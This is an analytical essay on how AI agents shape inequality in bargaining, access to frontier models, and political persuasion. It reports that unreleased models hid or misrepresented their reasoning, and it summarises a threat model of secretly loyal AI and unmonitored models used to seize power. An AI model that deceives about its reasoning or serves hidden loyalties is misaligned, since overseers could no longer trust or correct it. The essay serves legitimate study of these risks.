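An earlier experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, published in 2023, found a similar pattern in writing. They paid 453 college-educated professionals to do short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and brief reports, and gave a random half of them ChatGPT for the second task. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and their work scored 18% higher. The gap between strong and weak writers also narrowed. The chatbot is now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly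 useful as early evidence that the levelling effect wasn't peculiar to one company.

The evidence on programmers is less certain. In a 2026 paper in *Management Science*, Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who used an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Less experienced developers were more likely to use the assistant and gained more from it.

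None of the people in these experiments were competing against someone who also had AI. A support worker who solves a customer's problem isn't taking anything from a colleague, so when both work better, both gain power to act. The experiments are weaker evidence about bargaining power, partly because the employer can keep much of the extra output. A novice who performs like an experienced worker is more useful to the company, but so is every other novice with the same assistant, and the company may need fewer of them.

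*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) raises a related doubt. It accepts that AI has improved the performance of less experienced staff who use it as a tool, but argues that it is far from clear this would continue once agents run whole workflows with little human help. It also cites studies of industries exposed to AI in which companies hired fewer junior staff, while employment of senior staff held steady or grew. Studies of the whole economy have so far found relative stability, so the effect may be limited. If it spreads, AI could help beginners who already have jobs while making it harder for others to get hired.

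### Kenyan entrepreneurs and harder problems

Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran an experiment that goes against the third premise. They recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave a randomly chosen group an AI mentor that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. The rest got a standard business guide. On average, the mentor had no detectable effect on revenue and profits.

The average combined opposite effects on two groups. In the working-paper version of the study, entrepreneurs whose businesses had done better than most before the experiment gained about 15% from having the mentor, while those whose businesses had done worse lost about 8%. Both groups asked the mentor for advice, but an exploratory analysis of the messages suggested that the low performers asked about harder problems.

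Gains and losses of this size would change the landlord's resources from 10 to 11.5 and the tenant's from 1 to 0.92. The landlord's share of the total would rise from 90.9% to 92.6%. The table doesn't include a case like this, in which AI increases the stronger side's resources and reduces the weaker side's.

The results in Kenya and at the support centre probably differ largely because the tasks do. A support worker gets a suggested reply to a familiar complaint and finds out within minutes whether it worked. A shopkeeper who asks how to save her business gets several strategies and has to choose between them, pay for one and wait months for the result. Advice to buy stock in bulk is little use if she has no cash. Accurate advice only helps people who can act on it, which is easier with money and experience.

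This was one experiment in one country with a model from 2023, so it doesn't show that AI advice generally harms people with struggling businesses. A current model might ask the shopkeeper about her cash before recommending anything. Still, it is a field experiment on the group Altman expects AI to empower, and starting a small business is closer to this kind of problem than to answering a support chat.

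### Availability, quality and quantity

People with the same skills may have very different AI. Sharp and colleagues define agentic inequality as differences in power and outcomes that result from unequal availability, quality or quantity of AI agents.

Availability is whether someone can use even one agent. The agent has to be sold and legal where they live, and it has to work in a language they know. They also need electricity, an internet connection and enough money to pay for the agent. Sharp and colleagues point out that access to a model isn't enough, because a working agent also needs software that connects the model to other systems and keeps it on task.

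People in rich countries use AI much more than people in poor ones. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. Anthropic found in September 2025 that countries with 1% higher income per person used its Claude models about 0.7% more per person.

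Growth rates are more encouraging. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, studied how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI reported from their study that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Sharp and colleagues credit this partly to an interface that lets people ask for things in ordinary language. These findings are compatible with Microsoft's. If use rises from 2% to 8% in a poor country and from 40% to 50% in a rich one, use in the poor country has quadrupled, but the gap has grown from 38 to 42 percentage points.

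Sharp and colleagues count several things as part of an agent's quality: the intelligence of its underlying model, its speed, its reliability, its disposition (such as how aggressively it haggles) and its use of tools such as databases and payment systems. They expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality. An agent with access to a tenant's bank records and email can assemble the evidence against a charge and send the complaint, while one that can only advise her to challenge the charge leaves that work to her.

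These features may not improve together. If running a good model becomes very cheap, almost everyone could have an intelligent agent, but the landlord's agent could still search a commercial database that the tenant's can't. Providers also sell better reasoning and faster answers at higher prices. Sharp and colleagues expect wide access to basic systems but continuing inequality in the most valuable uses. They concede that a basic agent may be good enough for most purposes. That seems right for tasks such as filling in a form, where a better agent helps little.

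### Stronger agents bargain better

A difference in quality has the clearest effect when one person's agent deals directly with another's. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI models bargain over 50 real products, which were electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, the buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. They exchanged offers for up to 30 rounds. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller, with five budgets for each product.

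To measure what a worse agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal with every pairing of models they examined. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, represented both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. When one of three weaker models represented the buyer instead, the buyer paid about 1% to 2% more. When a weaker model represented the seller, the buyer paid 6.9% to 14.1% less.

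The paper presents this second figure as the seller's loss, but it measures price, and the seller's profit could fall by a much larger percentage. If an item costs the seller $80 and would normally sell for $100, a 14% lower price reduces the profit from $20 to $6, or by 70%. The average payment was about $1.4 million, though, so expensive property must dominate these figures, and the effect on the price of a phone could be quite different.

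The seller's choice of model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model altered the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. A shopper with a free agent may therefore lose only a little on each purchase, but a small trader whose cheap agent has to sell to a large company may lose more.

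Weak agents also made mistakes unrelated to being outbargained. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to a price above its user's budget in almost 12% of cases. This happened most often when budgets were low, so the risk was highest for the users who could least afford it. Not all small models made this mistake often. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 0.36% of cases, the lowest rate of the nine models.

One result appears to favour poorer buyers. Agents with large budgets often accepted the first affordable price, while those with small budgets got bigger discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Part of this gap must arise because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can stay within it only by getting a discount. But some agents with large budgets revealed them and then paid more than the retail price, a disadvantage that a better model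 would probably remove.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded real people's belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each got $100 and had a short interview with Claude about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for them without further human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

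The company also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. For items that sold at least twice across the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was $20.05. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

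Here, unlike in the study by Zhu and colleagues, a better model helped buyers about as much as sellers. This is possibly because second-hand goods have no official retail price for both sides to start from, so a skilled buyer has more room to bargain.

The participants with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily occur by chance. People who can't tell that their agent is costing them money have no reason to complain, switch or pay for a better one.

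In terms of the contest formula, both experiments resemble a case where AI multiplies one side's resources by more than the other's. They don't suggest a high r, because the weaker side usually got a worse price rather than losing the whole deal. Neither experiment tested a contest with a single winner, such as a court case or an application for one flat. The consequences there could be much worse, because a slightly better agent might decide the outcome.

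### The same model in different hands

If unequal models were the only problem, giving everybody the same one would solve it. Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra tested something close to this in *Agentic Interactions* (2025). People wrote instructions for buying and selling agents that negotiated for them, and the researchers compared the results with those of people negotiating directly in the same setting. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that the researchers used the same model for every agent, so differences in results had to come from the people and what they wrote.

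If anything, the results varied more than when people negotiated for themselves. Who had written an agent's instructions often mattered more than the information it had. Imas and colleagues also found that people's personality traits shaped how their agents behaved. They call the ability to get an agent to pursue what one actually wants "machine fluency", and suggest that it could be a new source of inequality (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions*, 2025).

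This is the closest match to the case in which AI multiplies both sides' resources by five. Everybody got the same powerful tool, and the differences between people remained. The slightly wider spread would fit an r a little above 1, but it could also arise because people differ more in how well they write instructions than in how well they haggle.

Anthropic's experiments seem to contradict this. In *Project Deal*, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices, after adjusting for their higher asking prices. In *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. Anthropic then repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

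However, in a competition run by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, where 286 people instructed agents that carried out 182,812 negotiations, prompt strategy appeared to be a central cause of success. Its participants were competing with their prompts, while Anthropic's employees were chatting about a snowboard or a novel and had little reason to refine what they said. Anthropic has also tested mostly its own models and staff. Instructions probably matter a great deal when people work hard on them, and the model probably matters more when people put in less effort.

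If so, giving everyone the same model would help the many people who will never write a careful prompt, because it would remove the disadvantage of a weak agent. Large companies would still have an advantage, since they can pay somebody to test a thousand versions of a negotiating prompt before using one on customers. A provider could reduce that advantage by building good negotiating habits into the model itself.

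*Project Swap* also suggests that agents need information about the people they represent. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about what people wanted, and less because of how they traded. An agent with access to years of someone's messages and purchases would presumably do better, which gives people a reason to share more of their private information with a provider to get the full benefit of access.

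### How many agents each side can run

Quantity, the last of the three dimensions, could matter even if everyone had the same model and used it equally well. Sharp and colleagues describe running many agents at once as closer to directing a workforce than to having a better tool. In a dispute with a tenant, a property company could set separate agents to check every clause in the lease, search for relevant court decisions and draft replies to each of the tenant's arguments. The tenant's free agent might do the same jobs one at a time until it reached its daily limit.

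Studies cited by Sharp and colleagues found that adding agents can improve performance on complex tasks, particularly hard ones, and that several modest agents can sometimes beat a single stronger one. But when the agents are very similar, their work overlaps and extra ones add little. A company with a thousand copies of one model may therefore have much less than a thousand times the tenant's ability.

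Ordinary people can also benefit from their numbers. A company might use a swarm of agents to flood a public consultation with comments, but 50,000 residents with one agent each could submit more, and could prove that real people stood behind them. The residents would have to act together, so it matters whether agents can help people organise, as Pattison and colleagues hope. If they can, having an agent each could be worth far more to the residents as a group than to any of them alone.

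Some proposals would guarantee everybody a reasonable minimum. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that all citizens are entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have better agents or more of them. Pattison and colleagues also mention a baseline service, and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Such matching could work in an online marketplace with many sellers, but it wouldn't help a tenant with one landlord or a patient whose only insurer has rejected a claim.

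Pattison and colleagues also think it an open question whether inequality between agents is more troubling than existing inequality. That is a fair point, because most tenants would otherwise have no representation at all. In the table, the tenant's share rises from 9.1% when neither side has AI to 35.5% when both get 10 extra units. If the landlord then triples her resources from 20 to 60 by running more agents, the tenant's share falls to 15.5%. That is still more than the tenant had without AI, but a guaranteed minimum would have to rise with what the strongest users can buy for the tenant to keep most of her gain.

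## Who decides who gets the strongest systems

A company that wants the best agent for its next dispute may be unable to buy one at any price. In 2026, AI companies and then the American government began to decide who could use the most capable systems, and on what conditions.

### Four ways to limit access

Suppose a company trains a model that can open almost any electronic lock. It could keep the model for its own staff, which is exclusive access. It could lend the model to lock makers for three months before anyone else gets it, which is staged access. It could sell the model to everybody but let only licensed locksmiths use it on other people's locks, which is tiered access. Hosted access is also revocable, because the company can cut off a locksmith, or a whole country, whenever it likes.

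Exclusive access gives the company the most power, since it can open locks that nobody else can, perhaps without anyone knowing. With staged access, the company gives up its monopoly but decides who gets a head start. A lock maker without early access may lose customers to competitors who have already fixed their products, and some of those customers won't come back when the three months are over.

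Tiered access gives the company more lasting power, because the company keeps deciding which purposes are legitimate. If it can revoke access, it has power over anyone who relies on the model, such as a locksmith who has thrown away his old tools.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic used staged access when it held back its Mythos model in April 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, more than 40 organisations got Claude Mythos Preview to check their own code and open-source software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, took part in Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered the companies testing the model up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

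Anthropic had good reasons to hold the model back. Its previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands. It could also write code to exploit them. In tests, it reproduced a flaw and produced a working attack on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. One flaw it found had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

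A defender has to close every way into a system because an attacker needs only one. If everyone had got Mythos Preview on the same day, attackers could have begun exploiting the flaws it found before defenders had repaired many of them. Axios reports that China had already used Anthropic's models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations.

The benefits of this kind of restriction also reach people without access. When Apple repairs a flaw, a tenant who has never heard of Mythos gets a safer phone with her next update. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. By contrast, a strong agent that argues for a landlord gives her tenant no comparable benefit.

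The length of the head start defenders need depends heavily on how fast they can make repairs. Suppose there are 40,000 flaws and defenders fix 100 a day. After six months they have fixed about 18,000 and need roughly seven more months to finish. Graham expected other companies to release similar models in 6 to 18 months, so these defenders might or might not finish in time. Four times as many defenders working at the same speed would finish in 100 days. The flaw and repair figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company that restricts a model for the sake of defence should want to admit more defenders quickly, even though each new user could misuse the model or leak what it finds.

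A head start for defenders is less useful against biological weapons, because a vaccine can't reach millions of people overnight the way a software fix can reach their phones. For AI abilities that could help someone make such weapons, a lasting limit on what most people can ask the systems makes more sense than a delay of a few months.

### Companies that choose their customers

By early June, Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for it. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also needed a good model, and Anthropic and OpenAI decided who could have one. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI vetted researchers and organisations and gave those it accepted a version of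 GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions to hunt for bugs and study malicious software.

Axios also points out that selective access lets the companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone. The safety argument could still be right, but the companies have a conflict of interest, because they judge which defenders to trust and may also profit from them as customers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services and Google among its launch partners, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Their inclusion isn't evidence of favouritism, because so much of the world's software depends on them that they would have been obvious choices anyway.

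On 9 June, Anthropic added tiered access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes two new models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for people who already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 had safeguards against infrastructure hacking and sensitive biology questions, and passed risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, conceded that Fable 5 might also turn away some legitimate security work.

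Anthropic describes their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as the same model with different safeguards, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one. Anyone has been able to buy Fable 5.1 since 1 September, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1. A vetted bank may therefore get a full answer to a question that the same model won't fully answer for a freelance security researcher.

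Selective access could matter a great deal in science. According to unconfirmed accounts from theoretical physics, a small, so far entirely American group is seeking preferred access to models and computing power from the leading AI companies. At one workshop, some physicists reportedly wouldn't discuss their ideas in front of people connected to those companies, because they feared that others would use better models to develop the ideas first. The fear is reasonable, because the first person to publish a proof gets most of the credit, and a head start of a few weeks could decide who that is.

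### The government starts choosing too

Anthropic had planned to deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, but within days of the launch the Trump administration ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), so Americans lost access too.

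On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration would get its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said that this arrangement shouldn't become the long-term default and that it expected to offer the model more widely within weeks. An executive order earlier that month had set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, and described companies' participation as voluntary.

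The government soon went further, according to a CNBC report summarised in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Two unnamed sources told CNBC in July that the administration was dictating who could get new models through Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme. The White House said participation was voluntary, but a company that has just seen the government force a rival's product offline may not feel free to refuse.

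An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide who may use something that threatens national security. But it can use that power to reward its friends and punish its critics. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* raised this possibility in June, when OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber while Anthropic was still under restrictions. On CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, the OpenAI model scored 85.6% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Axios also mentioned reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed to the order.

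The government may have had a good reason to treat the two companies differently. Fable 5 was open to the public, while OpenAI was working with security companies and researchers. That could explain why the government stopped Fable 5, but not why it stopped Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also limited to a small group. Officials may also have known about dangers that CyberGym, which is only one test, doesn't measure. But neither the White House nor OpenAI answered Axios' questions, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the different treatment was justified.

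### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the sources, some of these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. People at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or even to stop training new ones.

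The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is hard to check from outside, but some of the evidence was public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to the Axios story by saying that Americans deserved to hear directly from the worried employees.

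If companies kept such models to themselves, outsiders might still buy products made with them or benefit from a medicine they helped discover, but only insiders could decide what to ask the models. Under staged access, outsiders can at least expect to get access later, while internal-only use could continue indefinitely. Internal-only use might not even solve the safety problem. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company also has to use it safely.

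Six days after the Axios story, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay about slowing down. He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Anthropic had nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, though it had recently updated Mythos and Fable.

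A pause in releases can widen the gap between a company and everybody else if the company uses the withheld model to build a better one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports two measures Amodei announced that bear on this. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable.

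Amodei wants the law to go further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that he proposes a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend, for models with greatly improved abilities. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block the company from training it, using it internally or releasing it. This matters because a law that only banned the release of dangerous models would let companies keep using them while no one else could.

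### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

A year before Mythos, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar predicted that AI companies would probably withhold advanced hacking abilities from the public for safety reasons. They worried about what the companies' leaders might do with those abilities. Their *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use very advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy.

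"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three risk factors. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leaders. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they serve one person or group while appearing neutral. And a few people could get exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy. Exclusive access makes the other two easier. For example, someone with the best AI could use it to hide a loyalty that weaker systems can't detect.

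The leader of an AI company or a government AI project could use that position to gain power. Once AI can do AI research, the leader no longer needs most of the human researchers, so fewer people use the newest model or know what it can do. He could demand an unmonitored version for himself, perhaps because monitoring slows him down, and assign more computing power to his own projects. When Forethought published the report, companies did not have to tell the public what their internal models could do.

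The leader would then have a very large workforce. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a model as capable as a person. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as an employee, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that AI will need no more computation than a human brain to do the same work, which may be wrong by a large factor.

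Forethought describes several ways to turn this workforce into political power:

- The leader could have it design military systems that are secretly loyal to him, and wait for the armed forces to adopt them.
- He could hack autonomous weapons that the armed forces already use.
- He could develop and build new weapons in secret, without human workers who might report him.
- He could use it to plan a political campaign, produce propaganda and find weaknesses in the constitution, and then remove the limits on his power one at a time.

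Some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces didn't intervene.

### Small leads and stubborn people

All this requires AI far more advanced than the models of 2025, as Forethought acknowledges. It also requires one group to be well ahead of anyone who might stop it, and in 2026 leads looked short. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Graham forecast that others would need at least six months to match Mythos Preview. That seems to have been too long, since GPT-5.5-Cyber beat the newer Mythos 5 on CyberGym less than three months later.

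Forethought argues that a lead of a few months could matter much more if AI speeds up its own development. If ability doubles every year, a company three months ahead has systems that are about 19% more capable. If ability doubled every month, the same lead would make them eight times as capable.

There is some evidence of acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI. That is far below the twelvefold increase in the example, and the company's rivals could speed up as well. Forethought also thinks executives could misuse their position when several companies are equally strong, but accepts that the risk is much higher when there is only one.

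People might also refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of government. Civil servants ignored his orders, a general strike shut down the city, and he gave up after about four days. But Forethought argues that AI could remove this check on power by doing the work of the soldiers, officials and strikers.

To survive a strike like the one in Berlin, a new ruler would need machines to run the power stations, railways and hospitals as well as the army. Few governments could automate that much without anyone noticing, and people could resist while the machines were still being installed. Forethought thinks a war or the threat of one could hurry governments into using autonomous weapons before they had dealt with such risks. That seems quite possible, but governments are much less likely to be hurried into automating a whole economy.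 Even so, a ruler with enough autonomous weapons under their control might be able to force people back to work.

The two dozen sources who spoke to Axios are another reason for doubt. An executive who tried to misuse an internal model today would have to hide it from many employees who understand the technology, and some of them would probably talk. This protection could disappear without much notice, because a company that replaces its researchers with AI, even if only to save money, also loses most of the people who could warn the public.

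### Can anyone hold the gatekeeper to its purpose?

A restriction meant to protect software should loosen once defenders have made their repairs or other safeguards can protect it. Anthropic did fairly well by this standard, since it offered the public a model of the same class, with safeguards, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a scathing Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic, quotes Amodei's estimate that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. The estimate is Amodei's own, but it fits with how soon OpenAI caught up.

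It is harder to check how a company uses the models it keeps to itself. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training the next model or will see the training start. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The blogger believes there was some delay, mainly because Anthropic had already mentioned it in a document for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. Companies' promises about safety would be easier to believe if breaking them carried a similar risk.

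Amodei's proposed law would provide some of this. It would require tests and audits by a government agency or a licensed third party, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. When he called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. They have a point, because a rich company can afford tests and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. But the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and the waiting period would slow the leaders most.

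A more serious problem is that the tests might not change anything. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, supports them but worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could meet the requirements on paper without making its models safer. He asks who decides whether a risk report is good enough. He also thinks AI companies haven't given outside evaluators all the access they promised.

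A government that chooses recipients also needs rules. Amodei wants officials to follow a clear procedure before they block a model, and June's events suggest what that procedure should include. If the government had published a limit of 80% on CyberGym for models without special approval, the limit would have applied to both GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5, and the government would have had to explain an exception for either. If it had also published criteria for recipients and set up independent appeals, a hospital that asked for Mythos 5 and didn't get it could have checked whether it qualified and challenged the decision.

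Forethought recommends that AI developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, so that a few people don't have exclusive access. Anthropic's list of more than 200 companies and governments is a step in this direction, but its purpose was to protect software, not to monitor Anthropic. A group meant to monitor the company would need access that the company couldn't revoke. An auditor who needs a provider's model to investigate that provider has a good reason to be lenient if annoying the provider could mean losing the model.

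## How advice from one AI system can shape many people's decisions

Most people who ask an AI assistant for advice have little reason to think about its provider, whereas an auditor who relies on a model at least knows who provides it and why that matters.

Suppose a city is about to vote on a tram line, and a resident asks her AI assistant what she should know. There may be fifty relevant facts, but the reply has room for five. The assistant can begin with the cost of £300 million or with the 40,000 people a day who would ride the tram. It can mention or leave out that more buses would be cheaper, and it can call the plan "ambitious" or "expensive". All of these replies could be true, but David Rand, who helped to run two large studies of AI persuasion, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still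 mislead by omission".

Most residents who read such a reply will vote the same way regardless, but a few will change their minds. If each of them had asked a different friend, some friends would have favoured the tram and others the buses, and their influence would largely have cancelled out. When residents all consult one assistant, its advice leans the same way for all of them, so most of the votes that change will move in the same direction. Whoever sets the assistant's behaviour can therefore influence the result without giving anyone an order. A lean that the provider hasn't noticed also changes the result, though the provider isn't exercising power in that case.

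### What a 2% shift does to an election

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100 million voters, 40 million consult the same assistant before an election between candidates A and B. Its answers lean slightly towards B, and 2% of those who consult it, or 800,000 people, switch from A to B. Each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the margin changes by 1.6 million votes, or 1.6 percentage points. For comparison, Donald Trump won the American popular vote in 2024 by about 1.5 points.

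The effect is this large only because the switches go in one direction. If 800,000 people instead changed their minds after talking to different friends, each equally likely to push either way, the typical imbalance would be the square root of 800,000, or about 900 people.

Rival assistants can reduce the effect or add to it. The change in the margin can be found by multiplying each assistant's share of voters by the net percentage of its users who switch to B, adding up the results and doubling the total. In the table, nobody uses more than one assistant.

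| First assistant | Second assistant | Net switches to B | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of voters, 2% switch to B | None | 800,000 | 1.6 points |
| 40% of voters, 2% switch to B | 40% of voters, 2% switch to A | 0 | 0 |
| 40% of voters, 2% switch to B | 20% of voters, 2% switch to A | 400,000 | 0.8 points |
| 40% of voters, 2% switch to B | 40% of voters, 2% switch to B | 1,600,000 | 3.2 points |

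Competition protects the election result only if the rival assistants lean in different directions. Companies that train their models on similar text and pay similar people to rate the answers may well produce models that lean the same way. Even when opposite leans cancel out in the total, they still change individual votes. In the second row, 1.6 million people vote differently because of an assistant.

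### How far a conversation moves a voter

Before the 2024 American election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had 2,306 people talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of its users who said they would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his share by 1.4 points. In Canada the following year, a chatbot arguing for Mark Carney raised his share by 5.0 points, and one arguing for Pierre Poilievre raised his by 7.2. When the pro-Poilievre chatbot had to avoid facts and evidence, the gain was 2.5 points.

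Rand told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect". But in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. They also note that about a third of the American effect on feelings about the candidates remained a month later.

An estimate of 2% is therefore realistic for a chatbot that openly campaigns, but it may be too high for an assistant whose answers merely favor one side. The experiment measured how people said they would vote, not how they voted. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In a real campaign, they would also hear from the other side.

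*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, examined what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

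Larger models were more persuasive, but only by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Instructing models to provide facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply instructing them to persuade. Giving models information about the individual user added less than one point, which should ease fears that AI will exploit each person's psychological weaknesses. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

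These results suggest that persuasive AI won't be limited to the owners of the largest models. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, produce at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model then picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, as much as a version of GPT-4o achieved. A local campaign could use the same method, but it would still have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, while the provider of a popular assistant already has an audience.

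### AI against champion debaters

Chatbots might do well in such experiments only because a patient conversation about politics is persuasive, whoever conducts it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, running four experiments in which leading AI models competed with people. They collected 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether their partner was human.

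The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, got about eight paid hours to research them, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat. The AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After this practice, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. None of the 275 people who took the human side in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

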